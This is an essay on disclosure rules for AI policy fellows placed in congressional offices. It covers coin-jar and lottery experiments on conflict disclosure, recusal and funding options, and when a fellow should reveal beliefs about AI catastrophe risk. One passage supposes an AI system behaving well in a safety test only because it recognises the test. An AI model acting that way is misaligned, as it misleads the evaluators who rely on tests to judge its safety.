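The best-known experiment is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), and Cain's dissertation of the same title describes it in detail. The researchers asked 147 students to act as either estimators or advisers. Estimators saw each of six jars of coins for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more the closer their guesses were to the jars' values. Advisers could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and gave the estimators written suggestions.

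Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, and a note on their suggestion said so. The others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In half of the sessions with these advisers, a note in large type told the estimator about the incentive, and in the rest there was no note. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, no disclosure | Adviser gains from high guesses, with disclosure |
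|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. Estimators who were warned seem to have trusted the suggestions less, but they marked them down by only about $2.50 more than estimators who weren't warned. The warned estimators earned about a fifth less, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

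The average guess with disclosure was almost exactly right, but only because the inflated advice happened to offset people's tendency to underestimate jars of coins. Individual guesses were further off than without disclosure. When Cain adjusted for the tendency to guess low, estimators earned $1.42 with disclosure and $1.89 without it, a clearer difference than in the unadjusted results.

The researchers offer two explanations for the worse advice. Advisers may feel free to exaggerate once the other person has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. They may also exaggerate on purpose, because they expect the other person to discount what they say. In a follow-up, 261 people advised on or estimated the prices of four houses near the university. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested an average of $236,137 without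 disclosure and $255,394 when they had to handwrite a disclosure.

Estimators could in principle have corrected for this, but people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain describes another test where 112 students answered questions on topics such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

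### Pressure to take the advice

People can also follow advice that they have come to trust less. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain asked people to choose between two lotteries, one with clearly better prizes. An adviser won something only if the person chose the worse lottery. In the first of six experiments, 42% chose the worse lottery when the adviser kept quiet about this incentive, and 76% did when the adviser disclosed it. People who heard the disclosure trusted the advice less but felt more uncomfortable turning it down, because the disclosure had come to sound like a request for a favour.

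The effect also appeared outside the laboratory. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes a man who offered ferry passengers $5 for completing a survey, or a lottery ticket worth less on average. When he made no recommendation, 8% took the ticket. When he recommended it, 20% did, and when he added that he would get a bonus if they took it, 42% did.

The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure. In one of Sah and colleagues' experiments, 75% of participants chose the worse lottery when the adviser told them about the conflict, compared with 53% when they read about it in their instructions. The pressure also eased when participants could decide in private. In another experiment, 71% chose the worse lottery in front of an adviser who had disclosed a conflict, but only 41% still chose it after the adviser left.

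Disclosure can increase trust. Sah and other researchers studied more than 250 recorded consultations in which surgeons told men they had prostate cancer. Of the patients whose surgeons admitted a bias towards surgery, 71% chose it, compared with 26% of the others. The surgeons who admitted a bias may have differed in other ways, but in a randomised test with an actor playing the surgeon, the admission still raised the share choosing surgery from 65% to 74%, apparently because it made him sound more expert. A fellow who warns a senator of a possible bias by saying "I come from the AI safety world" could likewise gain authority.

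### When disclosure helps

Koch and Schmidt (2010), in *Disclosing conflicts of interest*, also found that disclosure could make advice more biased, but the effect shrank or reversed as advisers gained experience and had reputations to protect. This is encouraging for an office that works with the same fellow for a year. Church and Kuang found that disclosure reduced bias when the person advised could punish a bad adviser, and Sah found that it reduced bias when advisers had a strong professional norm of putting clients first.

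Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these results depend on lies that are unrealistically easy to detect. For instance, Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a narrow range of possible values, so an adviser who went outside it was plainly lying, and feedback often exposed the lie. In real life, most advisers with conflicts of interest believe what they say. The dispute involves two of the critics' own experiments, since Cain ran the coin-jar study, but their point applies well to fellows. A fellow who sincerely fears an AI catastrophe isn't lying when recommending strict rules, and nothing that happens within the year is likely to show that the recommendation was wrong.

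The evidence that disclosure causes harm is also mixed. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither helps nor hurts*, deceptive advice and mistrust were as common with disclosure as without it, and advisers did not find deception more acceptable after disclosing. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied advisers with reputations to protect and still concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse. How much bias disclosure adds seems to depend heavily on the setting.

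The most useful result for a legislative office is that disclosing an adviser's conflict helped people when they also heard from an adviser without one. Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, repeated the coin-jar task online, using the average advice from the 2005 study in place of live advisers. He measured errors against what advisers without a conflict had privately thought the jars were worth. People who heard only from a conflicted adviser were off by an average of $4.85 without disclosure and $6.49 with it. When they also heard from an adviser with no conflict, they were off by $3.97 if they weren't told which adviser had the conflict and $2.75 if they were.

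Disclosure helped here because people could respond by relying on the other adviser. With only one adviser, they had to fall back on their own guesses, which were much worse. Robertson could not observe whether conflicted advisers would behave better if they knew someone else would check their advice.

He also found that warning people about an adviser's conflict of interest led them to discount sound advice from honest advisers, which raised their error from $3.56 to $4.77. Telling people that such advisers typically inflated their advice by $7.68 did not improve the average result. Some subtracted about that much, and others ignored the adviser altogether. Nobody can give a senator even a rough estimate of a fellow's bias, so an office that learns who funds a fellow could easily correct too much or too little.

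### How far this applies to a Senate office

The pressure to do the adviser a favour should be much weaker in a Senate office than on the ferry. Horizon pays a fellow the same salary whatever the senator decides, so rejecting a memo costs the fellow no money. Senior aides also reject drafts routinely, and the fellow has far less power than the people receiving the advice. But an office that wants another free fellow next year may feel pressure not to offend Horizon.

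Discomfort about implying distrust could also persist, since it doesn't depend on money. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) found it after disclosures of both financial and non-financial conflicts. A chief of staff may hesitate to suggest that a likeable colleague leans towards a foundation's views.

Moral licensing is harder to rule out. In the coin-jar study, the advice got worse even though the researchers wrote the disclosure, so having a third party disclose would not necessarily prevent moral licensing. But those advisers earned more the further they pushed the guess up, within limits, and had little reason to fear being caught. A fellow's supervisor, by contrast, can ask for the opposing argument, check the memo with committee staff and refuse to extend the placement. Horizon also has more to lose than any one fellow, because it wants to place people in the same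 offices year after year.

An office with other advisers is closest to Robertson's more favourable case if at least one of them is independent of the fellow's funder. In 2023, for example, an aide who knew that Open Philanthropy's money paid for the fellow could have sought advice beyond RAND and CSET, which the foundation also funded. Helping the host office find independent advice is the best reason to tell it who funds the fellow, and the office can seek that advice without estimating how biased the fellow is.

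Offices may still fail to ask for a second opinion. In Robertson's study, people with no adviser guessed least accurately and were the most confident, while those with two advisers and full disclosure were the most accurate and the least confident. An office's confidence in its position on AI is therefore a poor guide to whether it needs a second opinion.

Horizon could send the chief of staff its list of main donors before the office accepts a fellow, and the chief of staff could pass it to the senator. This would avoid face-to-face disclosure, which created the most pressure in the experiments. The office could then decide its position on a major AI bill without the fellow in the room.

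Members of the public don't have to accept or reject the fellow's advice, so most of the psychological findings do not apply to them. They can use disclosure to scrutinise the office, a benefit that *Insinuation Anxiety* acknowledges. Sah cites a study in which only 8% of participants managed to find their own doctor in a public database of drug-company payments. That is a poor result if the aim is to inform patients, but scrutiny of an office may require only one reporter or rival staffer to read the record of congressional fellows.

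### What each safeguard would prevent

Disclosure does not remove a conflict of interest. Sah and colleagues conclude that policymakers should focus more on reducing conflicts, and Robertson prefers advisers without them. The options for fellows vary greatly in how disruptive they would be.

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | Main cost | Who could adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the host office who funds the placement organisation | An office relying on a fellow without knowing whose money is involved | Little paperwork; some donors may object | Horizon or any host office |
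| A public register of staff with outside pay | Placements that outsiders cannot find or count | Clerical work; unwanted attention for junior staff | Each chamber of Congress; OPM for agencies |
| Recusal from a whole subject | Fellows working on their funder's priorities | The expertise the office wanted | Host offices |
| Recusal from particular matters | Fellows working where a funder or recent employer has a direct stake | Other staff must take over some assignments | Host offices |
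| A cap on each donor's share | A placement organisation depending on one donor | Slower growth, especially at the start | Placement organisations |
| Pooled funding under independent management | Donors steering selection or subjects | Donors may give less | Placement organisations and donors together |
| Publicly paid posts | Dependence on an outside salary | About $150,000 a year for each post | Congress; agencies within their budgets |

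Disclosing the funder is the easiest of these, but a name alone won't help much. "Good Ventures" would mean little to most chiefs of staff. They would need to know roughly what share of Horizon's money it supplied, what its founders want from AI policy and whether those founders have a stake in an AI company. For money that comes through donor-advised funds, Horizon could at least say how much is from people it cannot identify. Truly anonymous donors are less of a concern for an office, since Horizon can hardly try to please someone it doesn't know.

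A register of fellows would mostly help people outside the offices where they work. The Senate already makes supervisors report who pays a fellow, while the House keeps no such list. A useful register would cover both chambers and name the placement organisation's largest funders and the subjects each fellow works on. Researchers could then compare offices with and without fellows. The register probably would not change fellows' advice much by itself. Sah and colleagues cite research which found that laws requiring doctors to disclose industry payments were unlikely to have much effect on prescribing. A register would also make it easier to single out a junior fellow for political attack, so it should name the supervisor responsible for the fellow's work.

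### Recusal and the AI fellow who cannot work on AI

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight wanted offices to keep fellows from working on issues in which their backers have a stake. The experiments support this idea, because an office that cannot correct for biased advice may do better without it. But the reach of such a rule depends on how it defines a stake. A rule that covered a funder's priorities would have kept all 15 of Open Philanthropy's first fellows from working on their own subjects, AI and biosecurity.

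If fellows had to recuse themselves from AI policy, their offices would gain free staff but no AI expertise. The offices would rely more on aides who cover AI alongside several other subjects, and on companies that want to explain AI to them, so recusal can add a bias of its own. A rule against working on a funder's priorities would also penalise foundations that publish their priorities, but not donors who have the same aims and keep quiet about them.

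Subject recusal makes more sense for programmes that recruit generalists. TechCongress is wary of applicants who want to work only on AI, and its fellows could move to privacy or government technology without wasting their training. A foundation concerned about AI could fund such fellows and accept that they would work on other subjects. It might well decide that this wasn't worth the money, and that decision would be some evidence of why it funds fellows.

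Limiting recusal to particular matters makes more sense for AI specialists. A fellow should stay out of decisions about grants to Horizon, its main funders or other organisations those funders support. The fellow should also stay out of inquiries into outside-funded staff and work that directly affects a company they recently left. This rule would have kept the former OpenAI employee in Senator Blumenthal's office off AI licensing, but not off most other AI work.

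The narrow rule becomes harder to apply when a funder holds shares in an AI company. Laws on the most powerful models affect only a handful of firms, so almost any serious bill on catastrophic risk could change Anthropic's value. If money from Anthropic's staff came to cover a large part of Horizon's costs, keeping fellows off every matter that directly affects the company would again exclude them from much of AI policy. Horizon could avoid this by limiting how much of its income comes from people whose wealth depends on one AI company.

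Where the funder has only a policy preference, an office could divide the work instead. The fellow would explain how a proposal works and what the evidence is, and a permanent aide would get a second opinion and write the recommendation. A fellow could still slant the explanation by leaving things out, and the aide would spend time that the fellow was supposed to save. But the office would keep the fellow's expertise, and someone on its own payroll would decide what to recommend.

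### Changing who pays

After its first year, Horizon could have afforded a cap on any one donor's share of its revenue. Good Ventures supplied about $11.8 million of Horizon's $29.4 million in revenue from 2022 to 2024. If Horizon had limited each donor to a quarter of the total and other donors had given the same amounts, it would have had about $23.4 million. It spent $9.7 million in those years, so it could have paid for every placement and still built substantial reserves. Horizon could not have survived a cap applied to 2022 alone, because almost all of that year's money came from Good Ventures. A new organisation would need a few years to meet such a cap.

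A cap on each donor's share of funding reduces any one donor's power to threaten Horizon's survival, but it does little about many donors who want the same thing. If dozens of Anthropic employees each gave a small share, Horizon would still depend on one company's fortunes. The cap would therefore have to treat donors with the same main source of wealth as one donor, which requires Horizon to know who its donors are.

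Pooling donations goes further by giving donors no say over which fellows or subjects their money supports. Robertson also favours blinding experts to the interests of those who pay them. Fellows could apply to a common fund whose managers chose them for technical skill and did not tell them which donor had paid for their place. This would weaken any sense of obligation to a particular donor, though people could probably guess the main donors if only a few foundations contributed. A foundation focused mainly on catastrophic risk might refuse to pay for fellows who study something else.

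If the government paid fellows itself, they would no longer have an outside salary. A standard fellow costs Horizon around $150,000. At that rate, the government could pay for 35 fellows, the number Horizon was training for 2026, for a little over $5 million a year, excluding training costs. Congress would have to fund the posts in its own offices. Agencies can already reimburse an organisation that lends them staff, as the White House did when it borrowed Ben Buchanan from Georgetown.

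If the government paid the fellows but Horizon still recruited and trained them, Horizon would still influence which experts reached Congress. An aide on a government salary could also still hope for a later job at a think tank the foundation funds. To undo the effects of Horizon's selection, offices would need to advertise the posts widely and choose from applicants whom no single organisation had screened.

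## What a fellow should disclose about beliefs on AI risk

Paying fellows from public funds would not change what they believe about AI risk. David Skaggs, the former congressman who called for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from", was concerned about more than funding. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he suspected an attempt to mask the programme's ties to the effective altruism movement as well as to Open Philanthropy and AI companies.

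Declaring a belief is more intrusive than naming a donor, so the best rule is probably narrow. A fellow should tell the supervisor about a belief that drives a particular piece of advice and answer honestly when asked about their beliefs, but should not have to publish them.

### How a belief changes advice

Suppose a fellow and a legislative director agree that licensing the developers of the most advanced AI would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by a twentieth. The fellow puts that chance at 10%, so licensing would lower it by 0.5 percentage points. The director puts it at 0.1%, so licensing would lower it by 0.005 percentage points. The fellow therefore expects 100 times as much benefit from licensing. If the fellow's memo covers only how licensing works, the director won't see where they disagree.

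Beliefs also affect how a fellow reads evidence and ranks problems. If an AI system behaves well in a safety test only because it recognises the test, someone who fears losing control of AI will see an early warning, while a sceptic may just see a badly designed test. A fellow who expects a catastrophe is also likely to rank biased hiring software low among the senator's priorities.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Politico that people should ask what the claims of catastrophe are based on, how likely they are to come true and how certain anyone is. He also complained that the network's influence was "all kind of hidden". An aide can hardly ask a fellow these questions without knowing that the fellow's advice depends on such a claim.

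People who fear losing control of AI do not always emphasise it. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, discusses 50 to 70 meetings that Akash held with congressional staff in May and June 2023 while working for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Akash was open about the affiliation and included loss of control in a longer list of threats, but rarely made it the main point. Akash found that the culture among AI safety people in Washington discouraged them from saying directly what they thought, but also accepted that some would lose influence if they did.

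Akash was an outside advocate, so staffers could weigh what they heard with that in mind. They are less likely to be wary of a fellow who works in their own office.

### The case against a declaration

Every aide has beliefs that affect their advice, and offices do not make permanent aides file a statement about those beliefs. Requiring only fellows who fear AI to declare their views would burden one side of a policy dispute.

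Labels are also a poor guide to what fellows think. *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled*, a forum post, says Horizon's fellows are not generally convinced that existential risk deserves priority, and that many people have not realised this. It also claims that some fellows work against efforts to reduce the risk. These claims are impressions from conversations, and some readers reported different experiences with a minority of Horizon people. Still, Politico's critics thought the network was uniform, whereas some people who care about existential risk find Horizon's fellows unreliable allies.

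The same discussion includes good advice for a host office, which is to ask which problems in AI policy the fellow considers most important, or what the fellow would work on if free to choose. A yes-or-no question about existential risk reveals little, because plenty of people would say they care about it without making it a priority. The open-ended questions would also help an office spot a fellow whose main worry is overregulation.

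Fellows' opinions also change, so a statement filed in August could be out of date by spring. Akash said in the original conversation that loss of control deserved more emphasis than it had got in the meetings. In a later comment on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Akash also reported becoming more convinced of the need to explain the risks from AI that automates AI research.

Horizon is badly placed to declare its fellows' beliefs for them. It says it does not screen for beliefs, so it may not know what they are. If it began collecting statements of belief to pass on to host offices, it would have the information to do the screening its critics suspect. A declaration might also give a fellow more authority, as admitting a bias apparently did for surgeons.

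### What the law lets an employer ask

A recent dispute over federal hiring shows how a question about beliefs can become a litmus test. In May 2025 OPM, the federal personnel office, announced an essay question for applicants to non-political jobs. It asked how they would advance one or two of the president's executive orders and policy priorities that were significant to them, according to Protect Democracy's *"Loyalty hiring" is politicizing the civil service* (2025). Protect Democracy, a campaign group, helped three unions sue over the question. The unions argued that it compelled applicants to voice political views and collected information about political activity that the Privacy Act protects.

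OPM later told agencies that they could leave the question out and should not score the answers. A spokeswoman said the essay questions "were never meant to serve as any sort of litmus test" (Bloomberg Law, *Federal Hiring Office Walks Back Essay Questions for New Hires*). On 11 September 2026 a federal judge, George O'Toole, blocked agencies from asking the question, but he found that he could not stop them from considering answers applicants had already given (Wagner, 2026, *Judge halts 'favorite EO' question on federal job applications*). A file of fellows' beliefs about AI would carry the same danger, because a later administration could use it in ways nobody had in mind when the fellows answered.

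*Trump's 'Merit Hiring Plan' Has a First Amendment Problem* (Ascher and Harris, 2025) explains the constitutional rule behind the challenge. In *Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois* (1990), the Supreme Court held that a government may not base hiring on political belief or association unless it has a vital interest in doing so, though it may choose certain high-level officials by their political views. Federal law separately bans discrimination for or against applicants because of their political affiliation. But only the Office of Special Counsel can enforce that ban, and it has advised that the essay questions do not violate it.

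It is unclear how far these rules protect a fellow's views on AI, partly because many fellows on loan to agencies never apply for a federal job. An estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe is a forecast, and agencies routinely need their advisers' forecasts and the reasoning behind them. Asking whether someone is an effective altruist comes closer to asking about political association. The safest approach for an agency is probably to ask everyone who does a certain kind of work about the assumptions behind that work, without asking applicants to profess any belief.

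Congressional offices have much more freedom. The Congressional Accountability Act of 1995 extended the main employment discrimination laws to their staff, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Accountability Act's Employment Discrimination Provisions* (2026) explains. But federal law also lets offices consider party affiliation and "political compatibility with the employing office" in employment decisions, according to the text on FindLaw. A senator who opposes AI regulation may therefore refuse to hire an aide who favours it.

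That provision covers employees on a member's or committee's staff, and may not cover fellows paid by outside organisations. Even so, it would be odd if a senator could consider politics when choosing permanent aides but not when choosing fellows. Religious discrimination remains illegal, so interviewers should ask only about AI policy, not about a candidate's faith. The First Amendment does not restrict what Horizon and most think tanks ask, because they are private organisations.

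### Silence, evasion and lying

Some AI safety advocates think that people who share their fears have a duty to say so publicly. Leahy and Gabe argue in *Lying is cowardice not strategy* that people who hide a belief are lying if their silence predictably misleads others, whatever their motive. They criticise people who privately want work on more powerful AI to stop but publicly support milder policies because they think a halt is politically impossible.

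Several readers thought this stretched the meaning of "lying". One compared it to wanting a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigning for $15 because it is more likely to pass. That is honest as long as the campaigner does not misrepresent the preference for $20. Another takes iron supplements every week without mentioning it, so people presumably assume otherwise. Silence of this kind is harmless because nobody relies on the information left out.

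Another commenter, who had talked to people in AI policy for a grant evaluation, said that many people promote rules for advanced AI by warning of bioweapons, which they consider a real danger, although they worry more about AI taking over. The commenter thought this was concerning but not a lie, since people in politics normally leave many of their beliefs unsaid. It would become a lie if someone asked them directly about a takeover and they implied that it was less likely than they believed.

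This seems a reasonable standard for advocates, whose listeners know they are hearing one side. A fellow has a stronger duty because the office relies on its own adviser to say which arguments are strongest. If a fellow leaves out the argument that settled the matter, the office does not get the judgement it asked for.

Even a direct question may not get a clear answer. At a Senate hearing, Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny of RAND what risk artificial general intelligence posed and how likely it was to matter soon. Matheny answered "I don't know", called the question difficult, and then discussed measures he thought would help in either case, such as third-party audits. One commenter on Leahy and Gabe's essay thought this answer did not reflect Matheny's beliefs, while another thought it was a stretch to call it a lie.

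The critic was guessing at what Matheny believed, and people can sincerely not know. But a fellow with a rough estimate could say "I don't know, but my guess is about one in ten", which is just as modest and more useful. The commenter who had spoken to people in AI policy advised anyone tempted to lie to prepare a truthful answer in advance that would not wreck their professional commitments.

### Whether candour costs influence

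People usually keep quiet about extinction because they expect to lose credibility and any chance of influencing policy. The evidence on whether this would happen is thin and comes mostly from advocates. Akash found congressional staff surprisingly open-minded, and some were already worried about AI escaping control, though Akash noted that staffers are polite to everyone. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, by Nate Soares, describes a dinner where guests cautiously suggested that AI might help Iranians with nuclear material. An elected official replied that they feared superintelligence would wipe out humanity, starting in perhaps three years.

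*The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, by the person who started a campaign at the advocacy group ControlAI, reports that 112 British lawmakers backed its call for binding regulation after it had briefed more than 150. A critic replied that only 35 of the 112 sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members. The critic looked up five of those 35 and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence. As evidence against openness, the commenter from the grant evaluation had heard second-hand of an effective altruist in Washington who lost standing after speaking openly about an AI takeover. A friend of Soares who helped draft SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed, is still unsure whether a blunter approach would have worked in 2023.

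Candour about these beliefs probably does a fellow less harm than it did in 2023, but a fellow's duty to a supervisor should not depend on the harm. A fellow who expects the office to trust a memo less once it knows what the fellow believes has good reason to think the belief matters to the office. The office may overreact, which is a reason to explain the belief carefully.

### A test based on the fellow's job

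The ethics of professional advice is a better guide for fellows than a debate about campaigning. In many American states, doctors must tell patients about risks that a reasonable patient would consider material to the decision. Lawyers must exercise independent judgement and give candid advice under the American Bar Association's model rules. Neither has to describe their politics to everyone they advise. The same approach suggests three questions for a fellow.

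- Is the belief material to this advice? It is if the fellow would recommend something else, or rank the options differently, without it.
- Would the supervisor be surprised to learn of it? A supervisor who has read the fellow's essays on extinction does not need a reminder.
- Has the supervisor or the elected member asked?

A fellow should volunteer a belief that is material and would surprise the supervisor. If the supervisor or the member asks about a belief that bears on the work, the fellow should answer truthfully, even if the fellow thinks the belief made no difference. A fellow can openly decline to answer a question about religion or private life, but should not give a false answer. Other beliefs can stay private.

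The question about surprise is useful because people are poor judges of their own biases. A fellow who fears a catastrophe may sincerely feel that the memo just follows the evidence. The fellow can more easily predict that the legislative director would be annoyed to learn about the fear from a newspaper.

The test applies equally to sceptics. If an office asks for a summary of the evidence on loss of control, a fellow who considers the idea science fiction should say so. A fellow who fears extinction from AI but works on rural broadband does not need to mention that fear. Permanent aides could use the same test, which would avoid treating fellows' opinions as uniquely suspect.

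### The supervisor, the member and the public

A fellow's first duty of disclosure is to the supervisor, who assigns the work and can get a second opinion. The elected member also relies on the advice, but may see it only after several aides have edited it. If a recommendation depends on the fellow's beliefs about AI risk, a sentence saying so in the memo is therefore more likely to reach the member than a remark to an aide. A member who asks about those beliefs deserves as frank an answer as the supervisor would get.

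The public has a good claim to know who pays a senator's advisers, but a much weaker claim to know a junior aide's private forecasts. The second claim is weaker because people can hold the senator responsible for decisions and ask the senator to justify them. If a reporter asks about a fellow's beliefs, the fellow can refer the question to the office, but should not deny a belief they hold.

Think-tank fellows are in a different position because they publish under their own names. The author's reply to a critic of *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* argues that many people consider it dishonest to believe in extinction risk, work at an AI policy organisation and not make the belief abundantly clear. That standard is too strict for a congressional aide, but reasonable for someone who publishes a paper on licensing. Readers cannot question the fellow in person, so the paper should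 state any assumption its conclusion depends on.

The choice of which AI danger to emphasise in public is mostly about persuasion. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that extinction is the wrong frame for building public pressure, although its author takes the risk seriously. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance could help get existential risk onto the political agenda. A senator's office can follow this advice honestly if it believes the arguments it uses. But it can choose which dangers to emphasise only if its advisers have told it all the reasons for their advice.

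### A memo on licensing

Maya, a hypothetical fellow, works for a senator on the Commerce Committee. She puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in her lifetime at 10%, mostly because she thinks people may lose control of AI systems. A nonprofit pays her salary with money from a foundation that prioritizes catastrophic risks. The legislative director, who knows about the nonprofit but not the foundation, asks her for two pages on whether the government should license developers of advanced AI.

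Maya supports licensing. She would rather not mention extinction, so she plans to argue that advanced AI could help terrorists make bioweapons and that China could steal poorly protected models. She believes both arguments and expects them to be better received.

Even if every sentence in that memo is true, it could lead the senator to a policy that Maya thinks inadequate. If bioweapons are the problem, the senator might sensibly drop licensing and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. If China is the problem, the senator might decide that licensing would slow American companies down and that better security would be enough. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares makes a similar point about campaigning. He says that the remedies for AI-enabled bioterrorism differ from those for superintelligence, and that when people rely on arguments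 they consider secondary, listeners tend to notice that the arguments look "off".

Maya can test whether her belief is material by asking whether she would still want licensing if someone solved the bioweapons problem and China fell far behind. She would, so her draft leaves out her main reason for wanting it. That would probably surprise the director, so Maya should volunteer her belief even though nobody has asked.

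| Disclosure | What Maya says | Who hears it | Objection it meets | Objection that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Who funds the nonprofit and what the funder wants from AI policy. She answers truthfully if asked about her own views. | The legislative director | Skaggs's complaint that an intermediary hides the funder | The memo omits her main reason |
| Moderate | The same, plus her main reason, her estimate and what she would recommend to someone who rejects it | The director and, through the memo, the senator | An office cannot allow for a belief it does not know about | The public does not learn her views |
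| Full | The same, plus a public profile giving her estimate, her funder and any ties to effective altruism | Anyone | Venkatasubramanian's complaint that the influence is hidden, and Leahy and Gabe's demand for public honesty | It invites litmus tests and goes out of date |

At a minimum, Maya could tell the director, "My salary comes from a nonprofit, and its largest funder is a foundation that wants stronger rules against AI catastrophes." That would be enough if she were writing about broadband. Here it would give the director a reason to get a second opinion, but the director might ask another expert about bioweapons and never discuss loss of control.

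For the moderate disclosure, Maya could add a short paragraph to the memo: "I support licensing mainly because developers may lose control of very advanced systems. I put the chance of an AI catastrophe in my lifetime at about 10%, though many experts put it far lower. If you find that unconvincing, the bioweapons risk alone may justify only narrower rules, such as screening DNA orders. Concern about China is a reason both for and against licensing, which could protect models from theft but also slow American companies."

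This is the best choice for the memo. The director can ask someone with a much lower estimate to read the memo, and the senator can reject Maya's forecast and still use her analysis. Maya also doesn't have to call herself an effective altruist or anything else.

The full disclosure would add little for the senator, who has already read the paragraph. In a public profile, Maya might write: "I think there is about a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe in my lifetime, and a foundation concerned about that risk helps pay my salary." This would make her easier to attack than the senator who makes the decision, and future employers could hold the estimate against her long after she has changed her mind. She may still publish her views if the office allows it, but the office should not make that a condition of the placement.

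The director might reply that the senator will never talk about extinction in public, and tell Maya to keep it out of the speech. She can honestly leave it out if the senator believes the remaining arguments. If the director also wants to cut the paragraph from the memo, Maya should ask that the senator hear her main reason some other way before deciding.
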